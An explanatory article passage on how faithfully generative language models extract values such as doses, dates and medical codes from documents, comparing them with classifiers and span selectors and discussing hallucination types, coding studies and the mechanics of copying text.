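# Faithfulness of generative language models in information extraction

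## What it means for an extracted answer to be faithful to its source

Information extraction turns documents written for people to read, such as letters, contracts and research papers, into values that a computer can sort, count and store, such as names, dates, doses or codes. Researchers have worked on the task since the late 1970s, and the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions that began in 1987, gave it much of its present form. Early systems relied largely on hand-written rules, and later ones on models trained for a single job. Today a general-purpose language model can attempt almost any extraction task from a written request, but it can also return a value that appears nowhere in the document.

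An invented clinic letter will serve as the example. The misspelling of "February" is deliberate.

> Clinic visit 3 March 2026. Ms Okafor, 61, was started on ramipril 2.5 mg daily on 17 Feburary. Her amlodipine was stopped because of ankle swelling. Blood pressure today 148/92. Review in six weeks.

The simplest task is finding names, or named entity recognition. A system marks "Ms Okafor" as a person and "ramipril" and "amlodipine" as drugs. Relation extraction links items, for example by recording that 2.5 mg is the dose of ramipril and that ankle swelling is the reason for stopping amlodipine. A system can also answer a question from the passage, such as why Ms Okafor no longer takes amlodipine. The last task is form filling, which is common in practice. Someone writes a schema, a list of fields with their types and permitted values, and the system fills each field from the document. If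 the information isn't in the document, the system should enter null, an explicit value that marks it as missing. The schema for the letter has six fields: current drug, dose, start date, blood pressure, stopped drug and allergies.

A generative language model does all four tasks the same way, by writing text one token at a time. Tokens are the smallest units of text that a model can interpret and produce, typically a word, part of a word or a symbol (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*). The model takes in the letter and the request, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A dose might come out as "2", then ".", then "5", then "mg". The letter influences the scores, usually strongly, but in ordinary generation the model can select any token at every step, including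 those that spell "25 mg". Some other models can only point to words in the document or choose from a fixed list.

### Kinds of departure

An extracted answer is faithful to its source when some passage in the source states or implies it. A form filled in from a letter, for example, can be unfaithful to the letter in several ways.

| Field | Faithful entry | Unfaithful entry | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
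| Current drug | ramipril | amlodipine | real value in the wrong field |
| Dose | 2.5 mg daily | 25 mg daily | altered value |
| Start date | 2026-02-17 (year inferred) | – | – |
| Blood pressure | 148/92 | – | – |
| Stopped drug | amlodipine | no entry | omission |
| Allergies | null | no known allergies | filled blank |

The altered dose is off by a factor of ten but still looks like a dose. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images of documents, reports a similar real case in which the document showed a tax of 2.32 and the model returned 4.32. It attributes such errors mainly to misread digits. That cause cannot apply to a letter the model receives as typed text, but in both cases the user gets a plausible, incorrect number in the right field.

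Amlodipine under "current drug" is harder to catch because the word is in the letter and only its link to the field is false. This kind of error can be very common. Ning and colleagues ran 12 variants of extraction tools on 200 materials science papers to find bandgaps (energies that help determine how a material conducts electricity). Across all the tools, they counted 461 cases in which the value was in the paper but was not a bandgap, and 265 in which the material or the value was absent from the paper. In another 14 cases, a tool had swapped the values of two or more materials. The counts combine results from old open models, such as Llama 2, and tools that do not generate text, so they show the kinds of error that occur but not how often a current model makes them.

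If a clinical letter doesn't mention allergies, a model that extracts "No known allergies" from it adds the claim that someone considered the question and had no allergies to record. A reader may miss this addition because the phrase is so common in clinical writing. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for filling complex schemas, uses the word "hallucination" only for this kind of error, in which the model gives a value where the answer key has null.

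An omission is the reverse of an invented value, as when the letter names a stopped drug and the form does not. *ExtractBench* scores omissions separately because an invented value may put false information into the system that receives the data, while an omission loses true information. Omission was a severe problem in the bandgap study. Human readers found 220 records in the papers, and the tool that recovered the most, a set of prompts running on the Qwen2.5 14B model, returned 43 of them correctly.

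Omissions can also make up most of the errors where a model does well. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested gpt-oss:20b, a small open model, on ultrasound reports about endometriosis. The model reached 97.3% accuracy on dates and 92.7% on numbers, and most of the remaining errors in those fields were omissions or failures to fit the schema, such as not fully splitting a multidimensional measurement into its parts. The study's human extractor made the same kind of mistake, reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but failing to enter it in three separate fields.

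The scoring software for the fifth Message Understanding Conference, in 1993, already covered all of these categories. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* describes how it compared each completed form with a human answer key and gave every entry one of six marks: correct, partial, incorrect, missing, spurious (the system filled a field that the key left blank) or noncommittal (both left it blank). "Incorrect" covers both the 25 mg dose and the misplaced amlodipine. Distinguishing these two errors is useful now, because searching the letter for the words of the answer would catch the first but miss the second.

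### Normalisation and inference

A faithful answer must keep the document's meaning but need not repeat its wording. A database usually needs values to be normalised, which means rewriting them in a standard form without changing their meaning. Examples include correcting "Feburary" and writing 2.5 mg as 2,500 micrograms. Ning and colleagues recorded 114 entries with an inaccurate form of the value, such as "1.45 eV" where the paper had "~1.45 eV". Dropping the "~" makes the entry less faithful because it turns an estimate into an exact figure. They also counted 40 errors in units, such as 100 eV for 100 meV, which is a thousand times too large.

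An extracted answer can also be faithful if it is inferred from the text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of news summaries, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted neither paraphrase nor anything a reader can infer from the document as hallucination. This rule applies well to extraction. If the form had a field for the next review, "14 April 2026" would be a faithful entry, since it is six weeks after the visit.

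The start date is a borderline case because the letter gives the day and month but not the year. According to the letter, the patient had already started ramipril by the visit on 3 March 2026, so the nearest candidate is 17 February 2026, two weeks earlier. People also tend to omit the year when they mean the current one. However, the wording doesn't rule out 2025. The entry 2026-02-17 is therefore a good inference rather than something stated in the letter, and a careful record would include a note that the year is inferred.

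Maynez and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a system summarised an article about the contest for mayor of London and wrote "2016 London mayoral election". They classed the year as a hallucination, although it was correct, because the article never mentioned it. The clinic letter is different because a reader who had only the letter could work out 2026 from the date of the visit. If that date were missing, a model that wrote 2026 would be using information from outside the letter, and the entry would be unfaithful even if it happened to be right.

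### Faithful and correct

Faithfulness is a relation between an answer and a document, whereas correctness is a relation between an answer and the world. Ms Okafor may well have no allergies, but the answer "no known allergies" would still be unfaithful because the document does not support it. Conversely, if the doctor prescribed 5 mg of ramipril and the secretary typed 2.5 mg, the answer "2.5 mg daily" is faithful but wrong.

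*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates the first situation with a text that says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 gives the correct year but contradicts its source. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, they count the answer as a hallucination.

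An extracted answer should match the source even when the source is wrong, because people who read a value in a database take it as a report of what the document contains. They may want to compare it with other documents or trace an error to its origin. Suppose a letter gives a dose as 2.5 mg because of a typing mistake, and the correct dose is 5 mg. If the record has 2.5 mg, a pharmacist who finds a discrepancy can go back to the letter and discover the mistake. If a model silently supplied 5 mg, the record would be right by luck, and the faulty letter would stay in the file. A model that is allowed to correct its source will also sometimes change a value that was right. Correctness still matters, but checking a document against the world is a separate job that needs other evidence.

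What counts as a hallucination depends on the task. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher in open question answering might accept it as true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state what it takes as the reference for truth and which source prevails in a conflict. For extraction, the reference is the source text, and it prevails over anything the model learned in training. Extraction is therefore easier to assess than some other tasks, because an evaluator can check an extracted value directly against the text. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025),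 in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, say the same of summaries and contrast them with open questions, which need a reference answer from somewhere else.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers usually call these failures hallucinations and divide them into intrinsic and extrinsic. As Maynez and colleagues define the terms, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. The 25 mg dose and the misplaced amlodipine are intrinsic, while "No known allergies" is extrinsic.

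Neither term covers the omission of the stopped drug. Both terms come from work on translation and summarisation. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so they describe only what a model wrote. A study that reports a low rate of hallucination may not have measured omissions.

True additions have also been more acceptable in summarisation than in extraction. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that 76.9% of those written by the BBC's own journalists contained something the article did not support, mostly background the journalists knew. They accepted such additions if they were factual. However, in the summaries produced by the four systems they tested, all long superseded, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (information added from outside the article) were false. In extraction, even true additions are a fault, because nobody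 reading the completed form can tell them from values that came from the source.

The terms have shifted, so readers also need to check how each paper defines them. Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Under these definitions, "no known allergies" becomes an intrinsic hallucination, although it also fits their further statement that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic one. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. The letter leaves Ms Okafor's allergies unknown, so the invented entry would not count as a hallucination unless the evaluator also assumed that the letter was complete. Extraction needs a stricter rule, under which a value fails if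 the document does not support it, even if the document does not contradict it.

### Two studies that measure something else

"Faithfulness" can describe a model's explanations as well as the values it extracts. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*, tested ChatGPT on seven extraction tasks and reported that its explanations were highly faithful to the original text, with scores between 90% and 100% on every dataset they scored. ChatGPT gave a reason for each answer, and experts judged whether the reason was true to the text or fictitious, but only when the answer was correct. The scores therefore don't measure how many of the extracted values came from the document, and they exclude explanations for incorrect answers.

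ChatGPT's extraction scores in the same paper are far lower. The paper measures them with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the system returned. ChatGPT scored 67.2 for finding names in one set of news text and 4.5 for finding relations in another dataset. In a sample of event extraction, which means identifying an event and its participants, 4.9% of answers were correct, and the explanations for the correct ones scored 100% for faithfulness.

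ChatGPT lost some points by choosing the wrong label from a prescribed list, so the low scores do not prove that the values were unfaithful, either. When the experts judged whether its unprompted labels were reasonable, the share of acceptable answers for names rose from 69.0% to 93.3%.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, followed much the same plan with six medical datasets. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which was already several generations old. Experts found the explanations faithful in 91% to 96% of the samples they annotated, while F1 for the extraction itself ranged from 9.9 to 39.8. A second measure, which ranged from 82% to 89%, is closer to the faithfulness of values because it covers whether responses followed the instructions and kept to the input. But it also covers whether they kept to the permitted labels, so a response could fail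 for using an unlisted label even when every value in it came from the text.

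## What classifiers, span selectors and generative models can output

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and a span selector marks a stretch of words in the document, whereas a generative model writes each answer from scratch. The limits on classifiers and span selectors make some errors impossible but don't make others less likely. Each design's formula shows which errors remain.

### How each design produces an answer

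In most current systems, a neural network first converts each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The designs differ in what they compute from these vectors.

A classifier head computes one score for each of K permitted labels and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

> P(label k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

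Here s(k) is the score of label k. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the K probabilities add up to 1. The system returns the label with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier must label the amlodipine in the clinic letter as "current", "stopped" or "planned", and computes scores of 2, 1 and −1. These scores give probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, so the classifier returns "current". That label is permitted but wrong, because Ms Okafor has stopped taking the drug.

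The list of labels can also force an error. Suppose the only labels for allergies are "has an allergy" and "no known allergies", and the letter doesn't mention allergies. The two probabilities still add up to 1, and the classifier has to choose one label. It then adds information that isn't in the letter, just as a generative model does when it writes "No known allergies". Adding a "not stated" label makes the right answer available, but the classifier may still not choose it.

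Token-by-token tagging applies a classifier head to every token in the text. In the common BIO scheme, the tag shows whether a token begins an entity, continues one (inside) or lies outside all of them. In "ramipril 2.5 mg daily", the tagger should mark "ramipril" as the beginning of a drug, "2.5" as the beginning of a dose, and "mg" and "daily" as the continuation of that dose. T entity types require 2T + 1 tags, because each type needs a "begin" and an "inside" tag and all types share "outside". Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) used this scheme in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* for a collection of case reports with 113 types, which makes 227 tags. A tagger can return nothing by marking every token as "outside".

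A span selector chooses positions. Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, describe the usual form, in which the model gives each token one score as the start of the answer and another as the end. A softmax over all the positions in the text turns each set of scores into probabilities, and the system returns the span from i to j with the highest product:

> P(start = i) × P(end = j)

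In practice the end must not come before the start, and most systems also limit the length of the span. If someone asks which drug Ms Okafor takes, the selector can return "amlodipine", because the formula does not require the chosen words to answer the question. If someone asks about her allergies, it might return "ankle swelling", unless it has an extra position that stands for "no answer". It also cannot normalise, so the best it can return for the start date is "17 Feburary", with the spelling mistake and without the year.

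Taggers and classifiers usually need training examples for every label. GLiNER, a compact model for entity recognition, avoids this by comparing the text with labels that the user supplies in ordinary language. It scores candidate spans against descriptions of the entity types instead of generating the labels as text (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, *GLiNER Guard*, 2026). The simplest such score is the dot product of a vector for the span and a vector for the description, which is large when the two match. A user could add "drug that the patient has stopped taking" to the list of labels without training a new model. If no span scores above a set threshold for a label, the system returns nothing for it.

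A generative model computes the probability of an answer as a product, with one factor for each token:

> P(answer) = P(token 1 | text) × P(token 2 | text, token 1) × … × P(token n | text, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given", and "text" stands for the document together with the request. If the model gives "2", ".", "5" and "mg" probabilities of 98%, 99%, 97% and 99%, the probability of "2.5 mg" is their product, about 93%. Each token's probability comes from a softmax over the entire vocabulary, so a generative model is in effect a classifier that runs once per token, with tokens as its labels. Since an exponential is never zero, "25 mg" also has a nonzero probability unless constrained decoding blocks the tokens that spell it.

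The table compares the answers open to each design for a document of 300 tokens.

| Design | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Classifier with K labels | K |
| Span selector, spans of up to ten tokens | 2,955 |
| Span scorer with six label descriptions | 17,730 pairs of span and label |
| Generative model, five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10²⁵ strings |

The document has 300 spans of one token, 299 of two and so on down to 291 of ten, for a total of 2,955. The last figure is 100,000 multiplied by itself five times.

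The contents of the output set matter more than its size. A tagger with five tags can mark a 40-token text in up to 5⁴⁰ (about 10²⁸) ways, which is more than the number of five-token strings, but it can only mark words that are already in the text. A generative model's possible five-token strings include the correct dose and every incorrect dose that five tokens can spell.

### Early comparisons in question answering

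Some of the first measurements of how often generative models give answers that are not in the source text come from question answering. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, gave a generative reader, a model that answers questions from passages of text, 100 retrieved passages for each question. The reader was built on BART-large, a small model by today's standards. The share of its answers that were not spans of any passage was 6.2% on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, and 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. In one case, the reader wrote "guitar-electric transmission" where the passage had "turbo-electric transmission".

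Xu and colleagues also extracted spans from the same model using its attention weights. As a generative model writes, it gives each input token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the next step. The span started at the passage token with the highest weight when the model generated the first token of the answer, and ended at the one with the highest weight when it generated the last. They used this span instead of the generated answer whenever that answer was not in the passages.

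The fallback guaranteed that every answer came from a passage, but it changed accuracy very little. On the NaturalQuestions items whose passages contained the right answer, the share of exact matches rose from 58.3% to 58.6%. On TriviaQA, the share fell from 79.4% to 77.8%, and it rose (from 80.0% to 80.5%) only in a version that Xu and colleagues had also trained to attend to the correct span.

Deleting the answers that were not spans of the passage lowered the TriviaQA score by about three points, so some of those answers were correct. An answer can match the answer key without repeating the passage's wording, such as by using another form of a name. Searching the passage for each answer's exact text therefore overstates unfaithfulness in tasks that allow normalisation.

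Luo and colleagues compared generative readers and span selectors on twelve datasets, training each reader on six of them together. A selector built on part of the T5 model reached an average F1 of 81.6 on those six and 66.8 on the six unseen datasets. A generative T5 reader scored 81.2 and 63.7. The selector had about 335 million parameters and the generative reader 223 million, so the small gap on the training datasets is weak evidence that one design is better. The gap on the unseen datasets is wider, and selectors built on other models also outperformed generative readers of the same family there.

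On familiar datasets, span selectors did better when the question and passage together had fewer than 600 words, and generative readers did better on longer inputs. The selectors processed long passages in separate windows, so they may have missed context.

Selectors did clearly better on names with unusual letters. T5's vocabulary had no token for many of these letters, so the generative reader turned "Skłodowska" into "Skodowska" and "Katyń Museum" into "Katy Museum". A selector avoids this problem because it finds the name's position and copies the original characters. On answers with rare characters from unfamiliar datasets, the T5 selector scored 85.2 and the T5 generative reader 59.3. BART's vocabulary could represent all the letters, so the weakness comes from particular vocabularies rather than from generation itself.

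These datasets also suit span selectors better than many forms do, because every correct answer is a span of its passage. The ability to rewrite a date or work one out therefore gives a generative reader no advantage.

### Invented codes

Medical coding gives a clearer test of whether a model invents output, because anyone can look up whether a code exists. SNOMED CT is an international catalogue of clinical concepts, each with its own number. Entity linking means finding the phrases in a text that refer to these concepts and attaching the right numbers. A conventional linker chooses a number from the catalogue, while a generative model writes a number one or more digits at a time.

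Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They used 272 hospital discharge summaries and reserved 68 of them, containing 24,087 coded phrases, for testing. All the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system.

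Each model ran in four settings. In the first, the model received the phrases and had to give only the codes. In the second, the end-to-end setting, it had to find the phrases, give their exact character positions and write the codes. The third setting replaced the positions with a simpler reference, such as the third occurrence of "hypertension". In the fourth, the retrieval setting, the model found the phrases, a search program proposed five catalogue entries for each, and the model chose among them.

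Three language models were compared with three specialised systems that can return only codes from a catalogue: the open-source KIRI, Amazon Comprehend Medical and Emtelligent's own product. The ranges in the table cover the language models.

| Setting or system | Nonexistent codes, % of all codes returned | Nonexistent codes, % of distinct codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 13.6–19.3 | 34.5–52.5 | not reported |
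| End to end | 12.2–18.8 | 19.5–55.0 | 1.8–16.3 |
| Phrases found, no positions | 10.9–17.8 | 24.9–34.5 | 44.1–61.2 |
| Choice of five retrieved codes | 0–0.003 | 0–0.02 | 18.7–22.6 |
| KIRI | 0 | 0 | 77.6 |
| Amazon, best of five suggestions | 0 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Emtelligent | 0 | 0 | 89.9 |

Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist. The share is higher among distinct codes because most invented codes appeared only once or twice, while common real codes recurred. Each model invented codes slightly more often when given the right phrases than when it found phrases for itself without positions. The models had the most trouble with short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

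Most of the invented codes would be easy to catch because they break SNOMED CT's numbering rules. The last digit of each code is a check digit, which a program can calculate from the others. By the study's counts, at least 96% of the distinct invented codes in every setting without retrieval broke the rules, usually because this digit was wrong. Looking up each code in the catalogue would catch all the invented ones.

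Retrieval nearly eliminated invented codes, but F1 stayed near 20. This may be partly because the list of candidates was short, and a model cannot choose the right code if the search did not return it. The comparison with the third setting, where F1 was 44 to 61, is hard to interpret. Given the exact phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 coded only 45% of them correctly, so an F1 of 61 for finding and coding phrases together would be surprising. The scoring in the third setting may have counted a phrase as correct if the model found it, even if the code was wrong.

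The models did better with retrieval on another of the study's measures, which compares the characters that the system and the answer key assign to each concept. They scored 12% to 15% with retrieval and 5% to 9% in the third setting. Born and colleagues do not explain why the measures conflict, so their results do not establish that retrieval made the coding worse.

The answer key is the main weakness of the accuracy figures. Born and colleagues used a commercial engine to add to the original annotations and Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove doubtful entries. They acknowledge that this favours their own product, so its F1 of 89.9 is weak evidence of how it would perform against an independent key. KIRI also had an advantage, because they retrained it on annotations of the same kind, while the language models had no training on them. The counts of nonexistent codes don't depend on the key, because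 each code is checked against the catalogue.

A system that chooses from a closed list also reproduces the list's faults. About 3.5% of the codes from Amazon's system were real but no longer active, close to the 4% to 5% from the language models without retrieval. Amazon's system also returned codes from 14 national or corporate extensions of the catalogue, which a hospital elsewhere may not use.

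### Codes that exist but are wrong

A system can avoid invention and still perform poorly. Amazon's system invented nothing, but its first suggestions scored an F1 of 0.25 out of 100. Many were close in meaning but too broad or too narrow, such as "Adverse reaction" where the answer key had "Adverse reaction to drug". These are errors under strict scoring, and also for a hospital that needs the narrower code.

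The language models also chose wrong codes from the catalogue, and did so more often than they invented codes. When Born and colleagues supplied the phrases and excluded nonexistent codes, only 35% to 52% of the remaining codes matched the answer key.

Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, separated the two errors in a different coding system. They gave GPT-5 German reports of 100 operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the procedure codes that hospitals use in billing. They called a code that does not exist a "nonsense" hallucination and a real code attached to the wrong content a "misuse" hallucination.

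They repeated the task with different reference material.

| Material supplied with each report | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Coding rules for these operations | 79 | 8 |
| Phrases from earlier reports with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| All of these | 86 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. It lists the codes over 662 pages but gives little help in choosing the right one. The rules and examples provided that help, and accuracy rose with them. GPT-5 could still write any code in every run, so the experiment did not test the effect of restricting it to a closed list.

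Across the five runs, 94 of the 172 hallucinations were nonexistent codes and 78 were real codes used incorrectly. A program that looked up every code would catch only the 94. Lehmann and colleagues also note that nonsense codes are easy to detect, while misused codes are liable to end up in the record. For each of the first two runs, they report 44 correct and 66 incorrect reports out of 100, which is inconsistent because the counts add up to 110. The counts for the other runs add up to 100.

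### Encoders and language models at entity recognition

Entity recognition allows a closer comparison because generative and encoder-based models can both do the whole task. The usual alternative to a generative model is an encoder such as BERT, which represents each token using the words on both sides of it and does not generate text. A classifier head or span selector on top of the encoder produces the answer.

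Han and colleagues compared two Japanese BERT taggers with nine open language models on sentences from case reports. Language models beat the taggers only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The taggers, trained on 1,672 sentences, reached F1 scores of 83.6 and 84.1, while the best language model without fine-tuning reached 33.7. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both taggers, scoring between 88.2 and 91.4.

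The language models needed an output limit high enough to fit their full answers. The sentences contained almost 30 entities on average, and with a limit of 900 output tokens the same eight models fell to between 81.7 and 83.0, just below the taggers. Outputs reached the limit for about a fifth of the sentences, which held about half of all the entities. A tagger cannot lose entities in this way because it assigns one tag to each token instead of writing out a list.

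The study also shows that restricting a model to a closed list of labels can do little to improve extraction. MedGemma-27B, the best model without fine-tuning, used labels outside the permitted list for 218 of its roughly 7,750 entries. Constrained decoding prevented this, but F1 fell from 33.7 to 32.3. Nearly all of the model's errors were omissions, wrong words or wrong choices among the permitted labels, which the constraint did not address.

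Results on English texts vary with the material. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On CoNLL2003, a standard collection of news text, the best of them scored 93.9 and the best older system 93.6, a difference too small to be meaningful when based on single runs. On GENIA, a collection of biomedical abstracts, the language models trailed by at least four points.

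Zhan and colleagues categorised the CoNLL2003 errors of LLaMA3.1-8B and of BERT-MRC, an encoder that selects spans. Neither model produced an entity that was absent from the sentence or a label that was absent from the list. Omissions made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors and 13.7% of LLaMA's. A larger share of LLaMA's errors came from choosing the wrong type (38.2%, against 29.0%) or marking text that was not an entity (25.2%, against 11.1%). Fine-tuning on a short list of labels can evidently make invented entities and labels too rare for a test of this size to detect. The test covered only short news sentences and four labels, so the result may not hold for long documents or catalogues with hundreds of thousands of codes.

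The same experiments show that asking a generative model for positions does not make it a span selector. When Zhan and colleagues asked the models to give the start and end of each entity as character counts, the average score on CoNLL2003 fell from 93.6 to 61.6. A generative model produces these counts as it would any other number, and they can be wrong in the same way. The end-to-end setting of the SNOMED CT study also asked for character positions and had the lowest scores for the same reason.

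Even without fine-tuning, a language model can beat an encoder that needs no training on the task. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) compared small models that run on a laptop. Qwen3-4B scored 68.4 on 93 long news articles, and GLiNER-large scored 60.3. The two were close on clean news sentences, at 75.3 and 73.9, but GLiNER-large did better on noisy social media posts, scoring 59.9 to Qwen3-4B's 50.6. The encoders always returned usable output. The smallest language model, Qwen3-0.6B, failed to complete a valid answer for 27% of the long articles, while Qwen3-4B never failed.

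Chaganti scored the models on the articles twice, first against an answer key drafted by three other language models and then against a human-corrected version. The correction raised every encoder's score, by up to 3.7 points, and lowered every generative model's score, by up to 2.9 points. Systems tend to score higher against a key written by a similar system, which is another reason for caution about the accuracy figures in the SNOMED CT study.

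### Making a language model classify tokens

A large language model has more general knowledge than a small encoder, and a tagger can only mark words that are in the text. Ewais, Hashish and Ali (2026) combined these advantages in *Just Pass Twice* by putting a classifier head on a language model. They work for the company WitnessAI and tested their own method.

The obstacle is that a language model's vector for each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the clinic letter, "Her amlodipine was stopped", the word "stopped" comes after the drug's name, so the vector for "amlodipine" contains no information that the drug was stopped.

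Just Pass Twice solves this by giving the model the text twice in a row. In the second copy, the vector for "amlodipine" can draw on the whole of the first copy, including "stopped". The system classifies only the tokens of the second copy. It scores token i against label j as

> s(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ W p(j) + b(j)

where t(i) is the vector for the token, p(j) is the vector for a written description of the label, W is a matrix learned in training and b(j) is a learned adjustment for the label. One description stands for tokens outside any entity. Each token gets the label with the highest score, and neighbouring tokens with the same label become one span.

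On seven datasets that the system had not been trained on, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 74.1, compared with 66.2 for the best earlier method. Repeating the text raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score from 55.7 to 70.9. The system is also fast, because a model can process a known text in parallel but must write new text one token at a time.

Ewais and colleagues also report a score of 77.0 on political texts, compared with 67.1 for GPT-5. This comparison needs care because GPT-5's result depends on the prompt and, for two other systems, the same table gives averages over all seven datasets instead of scores on political texts.

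The method gives each token only one label, so it cannot mark an entity inside another, such as a protein name within the name of a DNA site. Like any tagger, it also cannot correct a spelling or supply a missing year.

### Which design suits which field

A classifier with the labels "allergy recorded", "no known allergies" and "not stated" is a good choice for allergy status, because the possible answers are few and known in advance, and the letter's wording matters less than its meaning. Classifiers become less suitable as the list of labels grows, because a longer list contains more wrong labels that look plausible.

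Taggers and span selectors are well suited to extracting drug names and doses. They return the exact characters from the letter and their position, so a reviewer can find them quickly. A hospital with a stable form and a few thousand annotated sentences can train an encoder and run it cheaply. If the fields change between projects, GLiNER or Just Pass Twice can work from field descriptions alone, with some loss of accuracy. None of these systems can return 25 mg in place of 2.5 mg unless both are in the letter, but any of them can assign a dose from the letter to the wrong drug.

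A generative model has the advantage when there are no annotated examples, when the document is long or when the value needs interpretation. It can supply the missing year of the start date, and fine-tuning can make it more accurate than an encoder. The designs can also be combined, with a generative model finding the phrase and a catalogue supplying the permitted codes, provided that the right code is among the candidates.

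Some values that seem to require a generative model can instead be computed from extracted spans. A span selector can't return the date of Ms Okafor's next review, but it can return "six weeks" and "3 March 2026", and a few lines of code can add them.

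## Why a model miscopies text that is in front of it

A generative model has no copy command, so to copy "ramipril" from the letter it has to predict the word token by token. It chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, not only from the text of the letter.

Small error rates add up over a long passage. If a model has a 99.9% chance of copying each token correctly, and errors are independent, it has only a 60.6% chance of copying a 500-token contract clause without a mistake. In practice, most tokens are almost certain to be copied correctly, but for a few, a wrong token is nearly as likely as the right one.

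### How a model finds its place

Researchers understand part of how language models copy text. A model has many attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the text the model has just written and raise the score of the token that followed it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The second, the induction head, uses this to find a token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the model splits "ramipril" into "rami" and "pril". When it reads the letter, the first head records that "pril" comes after "rami". When the model later writes "rami" in its answer, the induction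 head uses that record to find "pril" and raise its score. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so a model can copy a random password it never saw in training.

The evidence for this account is strongest in small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial token sequences. With induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

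A model can also copy a word's meaning without copying its tokens one by one. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy single tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning. When they disabled the token heads in Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, it could still copy lists of English words but failed on lists of random tokens. Asked to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". An intact model has both kinds of head, and it can miscopy text when the concept heads promote a different token from the one in the original.

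### Repeated text

Matching is unreliable when the same words occur more than once in the source. If a medication list has "5 mg once daily" after two different drugs, the last few tokens the model has copied match both places, and if it follows the wrong match, it copies the wrong next line.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were recent models in July 2026. The models had to copy strings of two symbols, or turn lists of simulated measurements into Python lists. Wen and colleagues chose inputs with many repeated stretches. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer. Accuracy also fell when the length stayed at 1,000 symbols and only the repetition increased.

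Wen and colleagues conjecture that models find the next token to copy partly by its position and partly by matching the surrounding text. In support, they trained small models to copy and found both patterns in the attention weights.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. Every position in such a run looks the same, so a model cannot tell when to stop by matching its output to the source. Given runs of 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 models produced too many characters for one, too few for another and none for a third. Few documents contain such runs, but price tables and contracts with near-identical clauses pose a milder form of the same problem.

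### The source margin

How close a token came to being miscopied can be expressed as a single number. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, call it the source margin:

> source margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

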